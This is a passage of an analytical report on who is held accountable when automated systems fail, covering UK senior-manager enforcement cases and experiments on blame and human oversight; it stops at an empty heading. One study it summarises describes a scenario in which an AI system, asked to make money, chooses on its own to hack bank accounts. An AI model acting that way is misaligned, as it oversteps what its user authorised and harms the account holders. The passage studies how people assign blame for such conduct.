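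Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer, was responsible for designing and managing the migration and for the bank's relationship with its main supplier, SABIS, a group of Sabadell subsidiaries. He had previously been chief executive of SABIS's Spanish company. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to him focuses on how he checked whether SABIS was ready.

SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, with which TSB had no direct contracts. On 5 April 2018, SABIS sent Abarca a letter saying that it was comfortable about the remaining tests and that three of the four subcontractors it considered critical had confirmed they were ready. All but one of the critical subcontractors' confirmations came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca didn't ask for an updated letter or check whether SABIS had questioned what its subcontractors told it. On 17 April he gave the board a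 written attestation. Its only paragraph on SABIS's readiness ended, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon." The board's papers didn't include SABIS's letter. The migration began three days later and was practically impossible to reverse.

The PRA described the letter and the subcontractors' confirmations as, to some extent, "forward looking statements of good intention or expectation". Knight's certificate had a similar defect. At both firms, someone senior signed a statement about plans or procedures that others treated as evidence that a system would work.

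The regulators fined both the bank and Abarca. Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings* gives the bank's total fine and its payments to customers.

| | TSB | Abarca |
|---|---|---|
| PRA fine before the discount for settling | £27 million | £116,600 |
| PRA fine after the discount | £18.9 million | £81,620 |
| Total fines from both regulators | £48.65 million | £81,620 |
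| Compensation to customers | £32.7 million | none |

TSB paid almost £1,000 in fines and compensation for every pound that Abarca paid. The PRA based his fine on his earnings for the tax year before the breach ended, £777,357, and applied 15% for the seriousness of the breach. It found no dishonesty or recklessness, and decided that it didn't need to increase the amount to deter others. A 30% discount for settling reduced the fine to about 10.5% of those earnings. He could not have paid a fine close to the size of the harm, and the same limit applied to the officer with $200,000 in Section 2. The threat of a fine can still make a manager ask one more question, if asking is easy and the manager expects the regulator to look.

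### What Abarca could have changed

Abarca had a good deal of power. He chaired the committee that managed the migration and had been instrumental in postponing it from November 2017, so he could evidently get a delay. He could easily have asked SABIS for a current report on the outstanding tests, and could just as easily have attached the letter to his attestation. The PRA had found a specific precaution within his authority that he didn't take.

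Abarca's power also had limits. Delegates of the board made the final decision, based on a 972-page memorandum that included opinions from the bank's risk and audit departments. External consultants had written more than 40 reports. The bank's chief risk officer had warned the board in October 2017 that TSB couldn't see the full risks of SABIS's service, and in January 2018 the risk department warned executives that an April date would mean departing from some of the plan's safeguards. So the directors had reasons to doubt the timetable besides anything Abarca told them. The technical faults were mostly in configuration, capacity and code, and Abarca did not write any of the code.

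The PRA concluded that his failings "contributed significantly" to the disruption. It didn't have to show that a better letter would have uncovered the faults or persuaded the board to wait, because Conduct Rule 2 concerns the steps a manager takes. Because he settled, no tribunal tested the point. It is fair to criticise him for trusting the letter, but less clear that one executive should have been the only person penalised for a decision that so many people reviewed.

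He is still a poor example of a moral crumple zone. The PRA faulted him for things he controlled, and the bank paid far more than he did, so blaming him didn't protect the institution. His case is the strongest evidence in this record that a named-officer rule can identify a useful precaution and the person who should have taken it.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London business meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but mistakenly created one of 349 stocks worth $444 billion (FCA (2024)). Citigroup's controls automatically blocked $255 billion of it. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares in portions before the trader cancelled the order.

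The system had displayed warnings about the size of the order. Better Regulation, a regulatory information service, explains that poor design let the trader override them. The pop-up was a form of human sign-off, but it asked the person who had just made the mistake to approve the order. A limit that the trader couldn't override would have been more useful, even if it had occasionally held up a legitimate large order. But the trader also stopped the sale, so the case is not a good argument for removing the human altogether.

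The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) imposed another £33.9 million for breaches that included lacking effective systems and risk controls for algorithmic trading. It was the PRA's first enforcement action under the algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the PRA. The regulators traced the control failures back to April 2018. They treated the trader's typing error as something a trading firm should expect, and announced no penalty for the trader. They also announced none for a senior manager, although the senior managers regime had applied throughout the four years of failures and someone must have been responsible for the order system.

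### A compliance officer at MoneyGram

A compliance officer's job is to make a firm obey the law, often against the wishes of colleagues who bring in revenue. Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money-transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) accused him of failing to run an effective programme against money laundering and to ensure that the company reported suspicious transfers on time. Fraudsters had used MoneyGram outlets to collect money from their victims.

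Steptoe's *Former MoneyGram CCO Settles with FinCEN and US Attorney's Office* reported that FinCEN assessed a $1 million penalty against Haider in December 2014 and that he settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar jobs. His lawyers had argued that the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering, doesn't make individuals responsible for a company's failures. Judge David Doty rejected this because the act allows penalties against individuals such as partners and directors (Thomson Reuters). Reuters' *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017) reported that compliance staff on Wall Street saw the case as a test of whether the government would punish individuals for institutional failures.

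It is hard to determine how much power Haider had. Bethencourt reports in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief* that he failed to overcome the sales division's resistance to disciplining and cutting off agents whom the company suspected of helping fraudsters. If he could have closed those outlets himself and chose not to, the penalty was fair. If his superiors would have reversed the closures, FinCEN punished him for failing to persuade them, and the managers who opposed him kept the revenue. The case settled before a trial could examine how much authority he had.

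Personal liability could still help a compliance officer in that position, because she can tell the head of sales that she won't risk her career for a suspicious agent. But the threat of liability works best when the managers who overrule her are at risk too. Otherwise, capable people may avoid the job, and the company can fill it with someone who asks fewer questions.

### How often the UK regulators punish a senior manager

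The FCA has rarely penalised individuals under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR). Its *FOI7699 response*, a reply to a freedom of information request, shows that it opened 37 investigations into individuals under the regime between 2016 and September 2020. Financial Reporter's *Just one senior manager punished since launch of SMCR* reports that a later request by the consultancy Bovill found a total of 64 investigations and one enforcement action. That action was the 2018 fine of about £642,000 on Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays (GRIP's *One senior manager punished in seven years under SMCR*). The fine was for his own misconduct in trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter, and did not involve a failed system.

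City AM's *FCA under pressure to close cases into senior management*, from about 2024, counted two senior managers with final notices and 33 investigations still active. The figures aren't fully consistent, because some include staff below senior manager level and some may include decisions that weren't yet final. They also come from the FCA, while the PRA brought the Abarca case. On any count, regulators have publicly punished very few senior managers, given that the regime covers about 48,000 firms.

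Mondaq's *Has the FCA made individual responsibility in banking a reality* reports that, of 24 closed investigations, 20 ended with no formal action and two (about 8%) ended in a fine or public censure. This is a better measure than the best-known summary, that 1.5% of investigations led to enforcement, because more than half of the investigations in that summary were still open. The 8% figure still doesn't show how likely a manager is to be punished after a serious failure, because nobody has published a list of serious failures in which a senior manager could have been at fault.

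Mark Turner of the consultancy Kroll told City AM that long investigations can damage managers' careers without evidence of wrongdoing and can cost more in legal fees than the eventual fine. If so, part of the regime's deterrent falls on careful and careless managers alike. Managers can reduce that risk only by keeping records that would end an investigation quickly, which may encourage paperwork as much as good judgement.

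The small number of penalties doesn't prove that the regime has failed, because managers may behave better when they know what they answer for, leaving less to punish. Most firms surveyed for a 2020 PRA evaluation said that the regime had improved behaviour, but they had an obvious reason to tell their regulator so. Banks joined the regime in 2016, insurers in December 2018 and other firms a year later, according to the FCA's *FOI0007615 response*. Researchers could test its effect better by comparing complaints, outages or rule breaches in firms that had joined with those in firms that hadn't yet, though the groups differ in many other ways and the pandemic began soon after the last group joined.

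The FCA has also done little to check how firms apply the regime. When it issued *FOI9010*, another reply, the FCA had opened no enforcement investigation into how a firm had implemented the regime. A firm that wrote vague statements of responsibilities or gave a manager duties without a budget would probably have gone unnoticed until something went wrong.

### Applying the regime to AI

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the Treasury and the financial regulators, published a report on AI in financial services. It criticised the regulators for a "wait-and-see" approach. HFW's *AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary, lists its main recommendations:

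- The FCA should publish guidance on how its rules apply to AI, including senior managers' accountability for harm that AI causes.
- The FCA and PRA should run stress tests specific to AI.
- The Treasury should designate major AI and cloud companies as "critical third parties", which would give the financial regulators powers over them directly.

The Committee can't impose any of this. Parliament published the official responses on 16 April 2026. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), the FCA pointed to its work with firms testing AI and to a 2024 update explaining how existing rules, including the Senior Managers regime, apply to AI.

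The FCA's position has some merit, because "reasonable steps" is a flexible standard and detailed guidance on particular AI systems could be out of date within a year. But a flexible standard usually becomes clear through decided cases, and the regime has produced very few. Abarca's is the only one discussed here that concerns technology, and it was a settlement. Managers therefore have almost no guidance on how much testing of an AI system would count as reasonable.

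His case suggests part of an answer. If a bank used another company's AI model to decide loan applications, a senior manager who only filed the supplier's letter of assurance would probably be in breach. She would have to find out which tests the supplier had finished, reassess it after early faults, and tell the board what remained uncertain. She could also test the model's decisions on the bank's own past applications. But she may be unable to learn how the supplier trained the model or what it will change next month, much as TSB couldn't see what SABIS's subcontractors were doing. The Committee's proposal on critical third parties matters because a regulator may be able to demand information that a single customer can't. Without it, a bank could name a manager who lacks the information to do the job, and the regulator would have to judge her on how persistently she had asked for it.

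### Managers who control the systems and staff who press the button

Knight's chief executive and Abarca could decide what to test, whom to employ and when to delay, while Knight's technician and Citigroup's trader could only make or avoid one mistake. Firms can predict that someone in such a position will eventually make that mistake, so having a second person check the work would do more to prevent it than fining the next technician. This is the strongest reason to direct personal penalties at people with budgets and authority over controls, and the penalties in the published cases are broadly consistent with it. Regulators fined no junior employees over the four failures, though they fined only two senior ones.

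Haider's case shows that a job title can be a poor measure of power. A chief compliance officer is senior but has less control than the head of a sales division if the company can ignore him. Regulators would need to look at who could spend money, stop a system or overrule an objection, and some of those people may not hold a named role.

Published decisions also leave out most of what happens to junior staff. A firm can dismiss a trader, cut a bonus or agree a confidential settlement without any regulator announcing it, and a technician who resigns after an outage won't appear in the FCA's figures. The notices can show that regulators mostly held the firms responsible, but personnel files would be needed to learn whether the firms then blamed the operators.

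## Experiments on whom people blame

Financial regulators had months to study logs, emails and testimony before they decided whom to penalise. Most people who judge an overseer have only a headline or a manager's summary. Psychologists can reproduce that situation by giving groups of people slightly different versions of a short story about an accident and asking how much blame each party deserves. If the versions differ in a single detail and the groups are large enough, that detail probably explains any difference in blame. Real accidents don't allow this comparison because no two of them differ in only one respect.

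### When the driver and the car both fail

*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) describes three such studies, and a longer version (Awad, Levine and Bonnefon, 2020) describes five. In most of the stories, a car kills a pedestrian it could have avoided. The car has a main driver and a backup driver whose job is to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either can be a human or a machine. A machine with a human backup resembles Tesla's Autopilot. A human with a machine backup resembles Toyota's Guardian, which takes over in emergencies.

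In some stories the main driver is on a safe course and the backup wrongly steers into the pedestrian. Participants blamed whoever made the mistake. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the party at fault 64 more points of blame than the other in the first study and 58 more in the second, and it hardly mattered which of them was the machine.

In other stories, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup driver does nothing. Both fail in the same way, but participants blamed the human more.

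| Study | Participants who judged shared control | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 online workers | Choice between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 online workers | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 people representative of the US population | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

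The gap seems to arise because people blame a machine less when it shares control with a human. Participants gave a machine 68 points of blame when its backup was another machine, but 57 when its backup was a human and it behaved the same way. Across the first two studies, sharing control with a human reduced the blame on the machine's side by between 11 and 27 points. Participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent, so they weren't simply expecting less of the machine. This is the most worrying finding for anyone writing a human-in-the-loop rule, because it suggests that adding a person protects the manufacturer's reputation even if the person does nothing useful.

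Studies 4 and 5, the last two rows of the table, are a reason to worry less. They used the same articles and questions, but the effect fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 when the researchers replaced workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk with a representative sample. The drop is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In the larger sample, 33 of 40 demographic groups still blamed the human slightly more, but the gap is much smaller than the 64 points that participants added for a mistake only one driver had made.

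The result of Study 3 is also fragile. The 2018 version reported no difference between human and machine in these dilemmas. For the published version, the researchers dropped the data on participants who had rated a programmer instead of the car or the company, and they simplified the statistical model. A difference of 3.6 points then became significant.

### Drivers who had no time to take over

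In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked whether the human could have prevented the crash, which these studies did not. They split 250 people evenly among five stories. In all five, a car drives itself without trouble for a long time, meets a situation it can't handle and asks the driver to take over immediately. The driver fails to, and the car crashes. Before the request, the driver had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, wondering what to have for dinner, reading the news or daydreaming about a holiday, depending on the story.

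Participants put most of the responsibility on the driver. On a 100-point scale, they rated the car about 65 points lower and its manufacturer about 56 points lower. They rated a distracted driver about 10 points higher than an attentive one, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between a driver who chose to look at a screen and one whose mind wandered.

Participants rated distracted drivers 31 points less aware of the situation, and less aware drivers as less able to avoid the crash. But when they considered a driver 10 points less able to avoid the crash, they reduced blame by less than one point, and the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

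Beckers and colleagues conclude that the public may be blaming drivers unreasonably. This is fair for drivers whose minds wandered, and fairer still for those who were watching the road but had no time to respond. It is weaker for drivers who were reading the news, since people who choose to make themselves less able to respond can't use that as an excuse, any more than a drunk driver can. Distraction in these stories reduces the driver's ability to respond, which should lower blame, but it is also a fault, which should raise it. The statistical model is meant to separate these effects, but a cleaner experiment would keep the driver attentive and change only the warning time, from two seconds to ten, for example. As printed in the paper, the long daydream also lasts only "a few seconds", which would blur the comparison between short and long distraction.

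The gap in blame between driver and car is far larger here than in the studies by Awad and colleagues, probably because the car asks the driver to take over. In their stories the machine silently stays on a deadly course, while in this one it detects that it can't handle the situation and hands over, so participants may feel that it has done its job. Autopilot certification standards treat a timely handover in much the same way. Participants who wrote about the manufacturer's shortcomings, including the car's design, blamed the driver less. This may mean that drawing observers' attention to the design leads them to blame the driver less, or only that people who already blamed the manufacturer wrote more about it.

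### Adding a manual mode

In practice, a law that requires a human override often produces only a button for taking control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which observers held a person more responsible if the person could in theory have taken control, even when the person had no time or ability to do so.

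*The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) summarises the individual experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about someone who buys a fully autonomous car in 2035, when such cars are safer than human drivers. The car swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half of the participants were told that the car had no manual mode. The other half, who were told that the owner had chosen the autonomous mode over a manual one, condemned the owner more. The pattern was the same for a robot surgeon that cut a healthy artery, an AI radiologist that missed a tumour and a stock-picking robot that bankrupted a widow. A later experiment with 454 Americans suggested two explanations. When a manual mode existed, participants thought the owner had contributed more to the accident, and they found it easier to imagine the owner preventing it.

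The owner with a manual mode had also made a decision that the other owner had not, so the two cases differ by slightly more than the button. But in the story the autonomous mode was the safer choice, so it is hard to defend blaming someone for choosing it. This result is the most direct experimental support for the worry that a stop button exposes overseers to blame without giving them power.

In each of these stories, though, participants still considered the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human operator. The manual mode reduced the institution's share, but the experiments don't support the idea that the human takes all of the blame. The first experiment also helps explain how a crumple zone can arise without anyone planning it. Most of the 97 Americans preferred a car with a manual mode even though it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better, so a manufacturer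 that adds a manual mode is giving customers what they want.

People still get some of the blame when they have no button to press. *Not in Control, but Liable?* (Zhai, Wang and Liu, 2024) reports seven experiments with 2,668 participants, including people from China and South Korea. The experiments compared the owner of a driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, each riding in a vehicle that injured a pedestrian. None of the three could control the vehicle, but participants held the two users of driverless cars more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. Participants' beliefs about how much control each person had did not explain the difference.

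### An AI colleague and an AI that robs banks

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether people blame the human or the AI. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told participants about a human who processes bank loans with either another human or an AI system. The team makes a morally serious mistake, such as discriminating against applicants, and the story doesn't indicate which member caused it.

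Participants held the human more responsible when the teammate was an AI. In four studies with about 300, 600, 300 and 600 participants, the difference was between 7 and 14 points out of 100. Dividing the difference by the typical spread of individual answers gives an effect size, *d*, which ranged from 0.24 to 0.71. At a *d* of 0.5, a random member of the higher group gives a higher rating than a random member of the lower group about 64% of the time. The effect is therefore noticeable, but individuals still disagreed a lot.

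The effect also appeared when participants judged themselves. In the fourth study, people who imagined doing the job rated their own responsibility at 45 with a human colleague and 56 with an AI. Those who judged a stranger in the same job gave ratings of 55 and 64. People rated themselves about 9 points lower than they rated others, and having an AI teammate raised their self-ratings enough to offset that difference.

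Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to perceived autonomy. Participants saw the AI as working within limits that others had set, which left the human as the one who could have questioned the decision. The researchers also tested whether the AI threatened participants' sense of worth and whether participants thought it had less of a mind, but neither explained the effect. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people who see a mind in an AI blame it more, but this concerns blame on the AI, and both findings could be true. The four studies weren't preregistered, so the researchers could have chosen their analysis after seeing the data, and all four were set in an imaginary bank. The effect appeared in all four, so it is unlikely to be a fluke.

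In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) described a user who asks an AI system to make money, which the system does by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants gave the AI 78 points of blame out of 100 and the user 45. They also rated the AI as more of a cause of the losses (80 to 42). A follow-up study varied who made which decisions.

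| Who chose the goal of making money | Who chose to hack banks | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | User | 87 | 47 |
| User | AI | 50 | 74 |
| AI | AI | 49 | 73 |

The paper reports that 159 people were recruited for this study, but its group sizes add up to 162. The discrepancy is too small to matter for differences this large.

### Why the two results differ

The two teams made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they appear to. The bank-loan figures compare a human who has an AI teammate with a human who has a human teammate, while Carro and Lagnado compare a user with an AI in the same story. Replacing a human accomplice with an AI could add 10 points to the user's blame and still leave the AI with more blame than the user. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human did the hacking, participants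 considered the human more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. In both papers, people seem to hold a human more responsible than an AI for doing the same thing.

The stories also differ in how clearly they identify a culprit, which matters more than whether the culprit is a machine. In the bank story, nobody knows who caused the discrimination, so participants fall back on general beliefs about humans and machines. In the hacking story, they know that the AI chose a crime to achieve an innocent goal. In the early car studies, when only one driver erred, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. *Who's to Blame?*, by Meier, Wylie and Laham, reports two studies of humans and machines acting independently, in which participants blamed whichever one broke a norm.

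Both papers offer autonomy as the explanation. When the user specified the hacking, participants treated the AI much like a tool and blamed the user. When the AI picked the method itself, they blamed the AI. The teammate at the bank presumably seemed more like a tool. If so, people may blame overseers less as AI systems visibly make more decisions on their own. But the effect probably has a limit, because there is no further change in the table's last row, where the AI also chose the goal.

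The most important difference for oversight rules is that the user in the hacking story, unlike an overseer, had no duty to check anything. Suppose the AI had shown the user a hundred-step plan that included the hack, and the user had clicked "approve". That user would resemble the backup driver who fails to swerve, and participants would probably have blamed the user much more, even if nobody could have read the plan in the time allowed. Carro and Lagnado didn't test this version, though a mandatory sign-off would create it.

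In some experiments, people judge a machine more harshly than a human for the same mistake. In the first study of *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, 198 participants read six crash stories and blamed machine drivers more than human ones, in both simple and complex traffic. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Blamed Differently?*, found the same with 2,647 participants when the story left out the details of the accident. The machine drives alone in these studies, whereas the reduced blame for machines that Awad and colleagues found applies when a human shares control. Machines may therefore be blamed less only when a human is also there to blame.

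### People who hand a task to a machine

A manager who buys a system and assigns someone to watch it is delegating a task, not overseeing the system. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, argue from a laboratory experiment that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to a machine than to a person.

The preprint *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021) first reported the experiment, which tested whether people judge an outcome differently when an artificial agent produces it instead of a human. A single laboratory experiment can't settle how employers would behave. A company often has records of who chose the machine and why, which could make punishment harder to avoid.

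If the result holds, then together with the car studies it suggests that the person who delegates to a machine gets some protection from blame, while the person left next to it attracts blame. No experiment described here put a manager, an overseer and an AI system in the same story, so none could show blame moving between them. Carro and Lagnado came closest by adding the AI's developer to the hacking story. Participants considered the developer a major cause and the user less of one than before, but their view of the AI didn't change. Mentioning someone further up the chain can therefore make the person at the end seem less of a cause.

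*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies in which 1,153 participants blamed both developers and users heavily for harmful algorithmic decisions. Giving participants a simple explanation of the decision made no difference unless the explanation was openly discriminatory, in which case they blamed the developers and users more, but not the machine. How much they blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought blaming machines made sense. People who think it doesn't can only blame a human or a company.

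Protection from blame could also change what delegators do. In an experiment in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, people saw agents' past reports and then chose one to report die rolls for them. They were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine. The experiment was about which agents people picked, so it can't establish that they were trying to avoid blame.

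### How responsible overseers feel

The drone experiment in *Don't blame me* is the best evidence of how overseers judge themselves. It found that overseers without a real choice felt less connected to a crash. Each of the 274 participants acted as an overseer, watching ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into problems such as bad weather or a broken camera, with seven seconds to choose among six responses. An AI system greyed out some of the unsafe responses, leaving six, four, two or one. In the first nine videos, it never removed the right response. In the last, every response led to a crash, so that everyone had a failure to consider when answering the questionnaire that followed.

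Participants who could choose only one response made the best decisions and felt the least responsible. Those with two, four or six options did not differ significantly on either measure. Based on the published test statistics, the number of options accounted for about 47% of the variation in ranked accuracy and 36% of the variation in ranked felt responsibility, which are both large effects.

According to the abstract, the number of options didn't change how responsible participants judged the AI or its developer to be. The results section also reports no difference for the developer, but it reports a significant one for the AI (H = 11.35, p < 0.01), with the one-option group differing from the six-option group. The results section is the better guide because it gives the numbers, and an H of 11.35 does correspond to a p-value just under 0.01 with four groups. But the effect is small, at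 about 4% of the variation, and the text doesn't state whether participants with one option held the AI more or less responsible. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the responsibility they stopped feeling moved to the AI.

Having one option resembles having to sign off on a single recommendation. Participants could also reject everything on the screen, but those with one option did so in only 22 of 700 decisions, which made sense because rejecting couldn't have saved the drone. A reviewer who could only approve a recommendation or leave a customer waiting would probably behave similarly, and she could reasonably feel that the decision wasn't really hers.

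Adding a single option, a real though mistaken alternative, restored the feeling of responsibility. A designer could instead add a pointless option and make an overseer feel responsible for a result she couldn't change, and the paper warns against such "pseudo-choices". Observers would probably hold her responsible too, given how a manual mode affects their judgments.

When overseers do have choices, their sense of responsibility may match their abilities more closely than observers' blame does. *Moral reasoning in a digital age* (2024) reports that when people imagined relying on an AI's wrong classification in a mushroom-picking scenario, their self-blame was related to their ability to recognise the mistake. The observers in the study by Beckers and colleagues largely ignored ability. An overseer who feels little responsibility for an error may therefore be judging her own control accurately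 while everyone else considers her evasive. Testing this would require having outsiders judge the same overseers who had judged themselves.

### Juries, regulators and employers

Awad and colleagues believe that juries will share their participants' bias and let carmakers off too lightly when driver and machine both fail. They therefore recommend that federal law set safety standards for cars with shared control. They compare this to the 1960s, when manufacturers had little liability for injured occupants until regulation required them to make cars that protected people in a crash.

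The recommendation may be sound, but the best study behind it supports it only weakly. In the representative sample, participants gave the human about 68 points of blame and the machine about 66. If jurors turned those ratings into shares of fault, the driver would get about 51%. The Florida jury in the Tesla case gave the driver 67%, but his behaviour was worse than failing to swerve. The jury also awarded punitive damages, which have no equivalent on a rating scale. Jurors hear experts for days, receive legal instructions and have to persuade each other, whereas participants spend a few minutes alone reading a few paragraphs.

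The researchers acknowledge that their stories are hypothetical and leave out the emotional details and opinion pieces that surround a real crash. They reasonably argue that this matters less when people judge strangers than when they predict their own behaviour, since the studies that found large differences between hypothetical and real responses mostly concerned people's own behaviour. Experiments are probably better at establishing the direction of a bias than its size, which changed fourfold when the researchers used a different sample. A mock trial with lawyers, experts and group deliberation would better test how much of the bias remains in more realistic conditions.

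The experiments resemble a regulator's decision less than a jury's, because regulators employ specialists, follow written rules and see the company's internal records. In the finance cases, regulators mostly penalised firms. Public blame in the first few days may still affect them indirectly. If the public is satisfied that a careless driver caused a crash, politicians have less reason to demand an investigation of the car.

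An employer's decision is probably closest to the experiments. A manager who hears about an AI system's error may read a one-page summary, talk to the employee who approved it and decide within a day, without an expert witness to explain why people miss such errors. The loan-processing stories describe roughly this situation. But participants have no stake in the answer, whereas a manager may have chosen the software, set the daily quota or promised savings to the board. This gives the manager more reason to blame the employee, though knowing that she is careful and having to replace her may be reasons not to. Researchers could measure the net effect by giving practising managers the same incident file and telling only half of them that they had approved the purchase.

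## Experiments on whether overseers can catch errors

People who blame an overseer usually assume she could have stopped the error. Researchers can test that assumption by giving people a system to supervise, making it fail and counting how many notice. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding tasks an overseer might have: taking over when the system fails, spotting and overriding its errors, and working with it so that the two do better than either would alone. In experiments, people often do worse at these tasks than oversight rules assume, although some overseers in real jobs have done better.

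### Why supervising a reliable machine is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers of industrial plants automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The rest is mostly watching the machine and taking over when it fails, which people do badly. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine's work. Matthias later made a similar complaint about supervising machines that have better information than their operators.

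One reason overseers miss errors is that attention falls when nothing happens. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't watch an uneventful display effectively for more than about half an hour. In an interview in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a driver of a partly automated car admitted forgetting to nudge the steering wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, until the car beeped and handed back control.

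Skills also fade without practice. Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) mentions research on endoscopy suggesting that doctors who repeatedly defer to AI become worse at diagnosis without it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that aviation tries to prevent skill loss by encouraging pilots to fly by hand occasionally.

An overseer can also lose track of what the system is doing, as the co-pilots of Flight 447 did. Steering depends on continuous involvement because a driver's eyes normally guide the hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment in which automated steering disrupted this coordination. When drivers took back control, they strayed further from their path and came closer to colliding with an obstacle.

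Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output and miss its errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omissions, where a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, and commissions, where a person acts on wrong advice despite evidence against it. Complex tasks and time pressure seem to make the bias worse. Having to answer to other people seems to reduce it, which supports the case for naming a responsible person. Some people show the opposite tendency, called algorithm aversion, and ignore a system after seeing it err, even if it is more accurate than they are.

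Finally, the fewer errors a system makes, the harder each one is for its overseer to spot. People who search images for something they seldom see, such as a weapon in a suitcase, miss it more often than people who see it regularly.

### Drivers who saw the obstacle and hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. Most of the researchers worked for Volvo Cars. The drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. Then the car in front moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag in their path. Of the 76 drivers in the main result, 21 (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

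The car's reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The researchers had also explained the system's limits and told drivers they were responsible for supervising it. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers crashed because they didn't understand that they needed to act. After the car had driven well for half an hour, they apparently expected it to deal with the obstacle.

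This is a problem for rules that check only whether a supervisor is paying attention. Uber's chiming camera system would not have helped any of these 21 people. The result also adds to the doubt about the investigators' estimate for Tempe, since some attentive supervisors would probably have waited too long for the car to brake on its own.

The 28% figure may not apply to real roads. Drivers on a test track may assume that the researchers won't let them come to harm, and people may react faster to a pedestrian than to a garbage bag. Most drivers avoided the object, so effective control was possible, but a company that put hundreds of people in this position could expect many of them to fail.

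A warning makes a large difference. In later experiments, nobody crashed when an automated car asked its driver to take over before the same kind of event. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues note in *Automation Aftereffects* (2022) that drivers in simulators have reacted later and swerved more sharply after a period of automation. On a test track the effects were minor, probably because the car prompted drivers earlier relative to the hazard. But a system can give a useful warning only if it detects the problem in time, which neither Uber's software nor Boeing's MCAS did.

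### Following a wrong answer

Shaw and Nave studied people who receive advice and have time to think. They used the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose puzzles each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first study, 359 people each tried seven puzzles. About two-thirds could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others.

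| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and accurate | 71.0% |
| AI available and faulty | 31.5% |

Participants consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When it gave them wrong advice, they followed it 79.8% of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%), and their confidence didn't fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

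The researchers call this "cognitive surrender", but participants with access to the chatbot still solved about 51% of the puzzles on average, slightly more than those without it, even though about half of its answers were wrong. The errors were also unusually hard to notice, because the wrong advice matched the answer many people would have given anyway. Nobody had told the participants that their job was to check the chatbot, as an employer would tell an overseer.

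In the third study, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. This group rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for a control group. The study can't separate the effect of the rewards from that of the feedback, and many real overseers never learn whether they were right.

Motivated participants still solved a smaller share of puzzles with faulty AI (45.5%) than without AI (64.2%). Suppose the overseer in Section 2 responded to a threat of punishment as these people responded to money and feedback. Her careful review would stop about 22 more errors in every 100 than a glance would, so a penalty of more than about $31,000 per missed error would make it worthwhile. She would still miss 58 of the 100. These figures are not forecasts, because the tasks are too different,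 but they put a plausible overseer between the two extremes in the Section 2 example.

### Reviewing an AI agent's work

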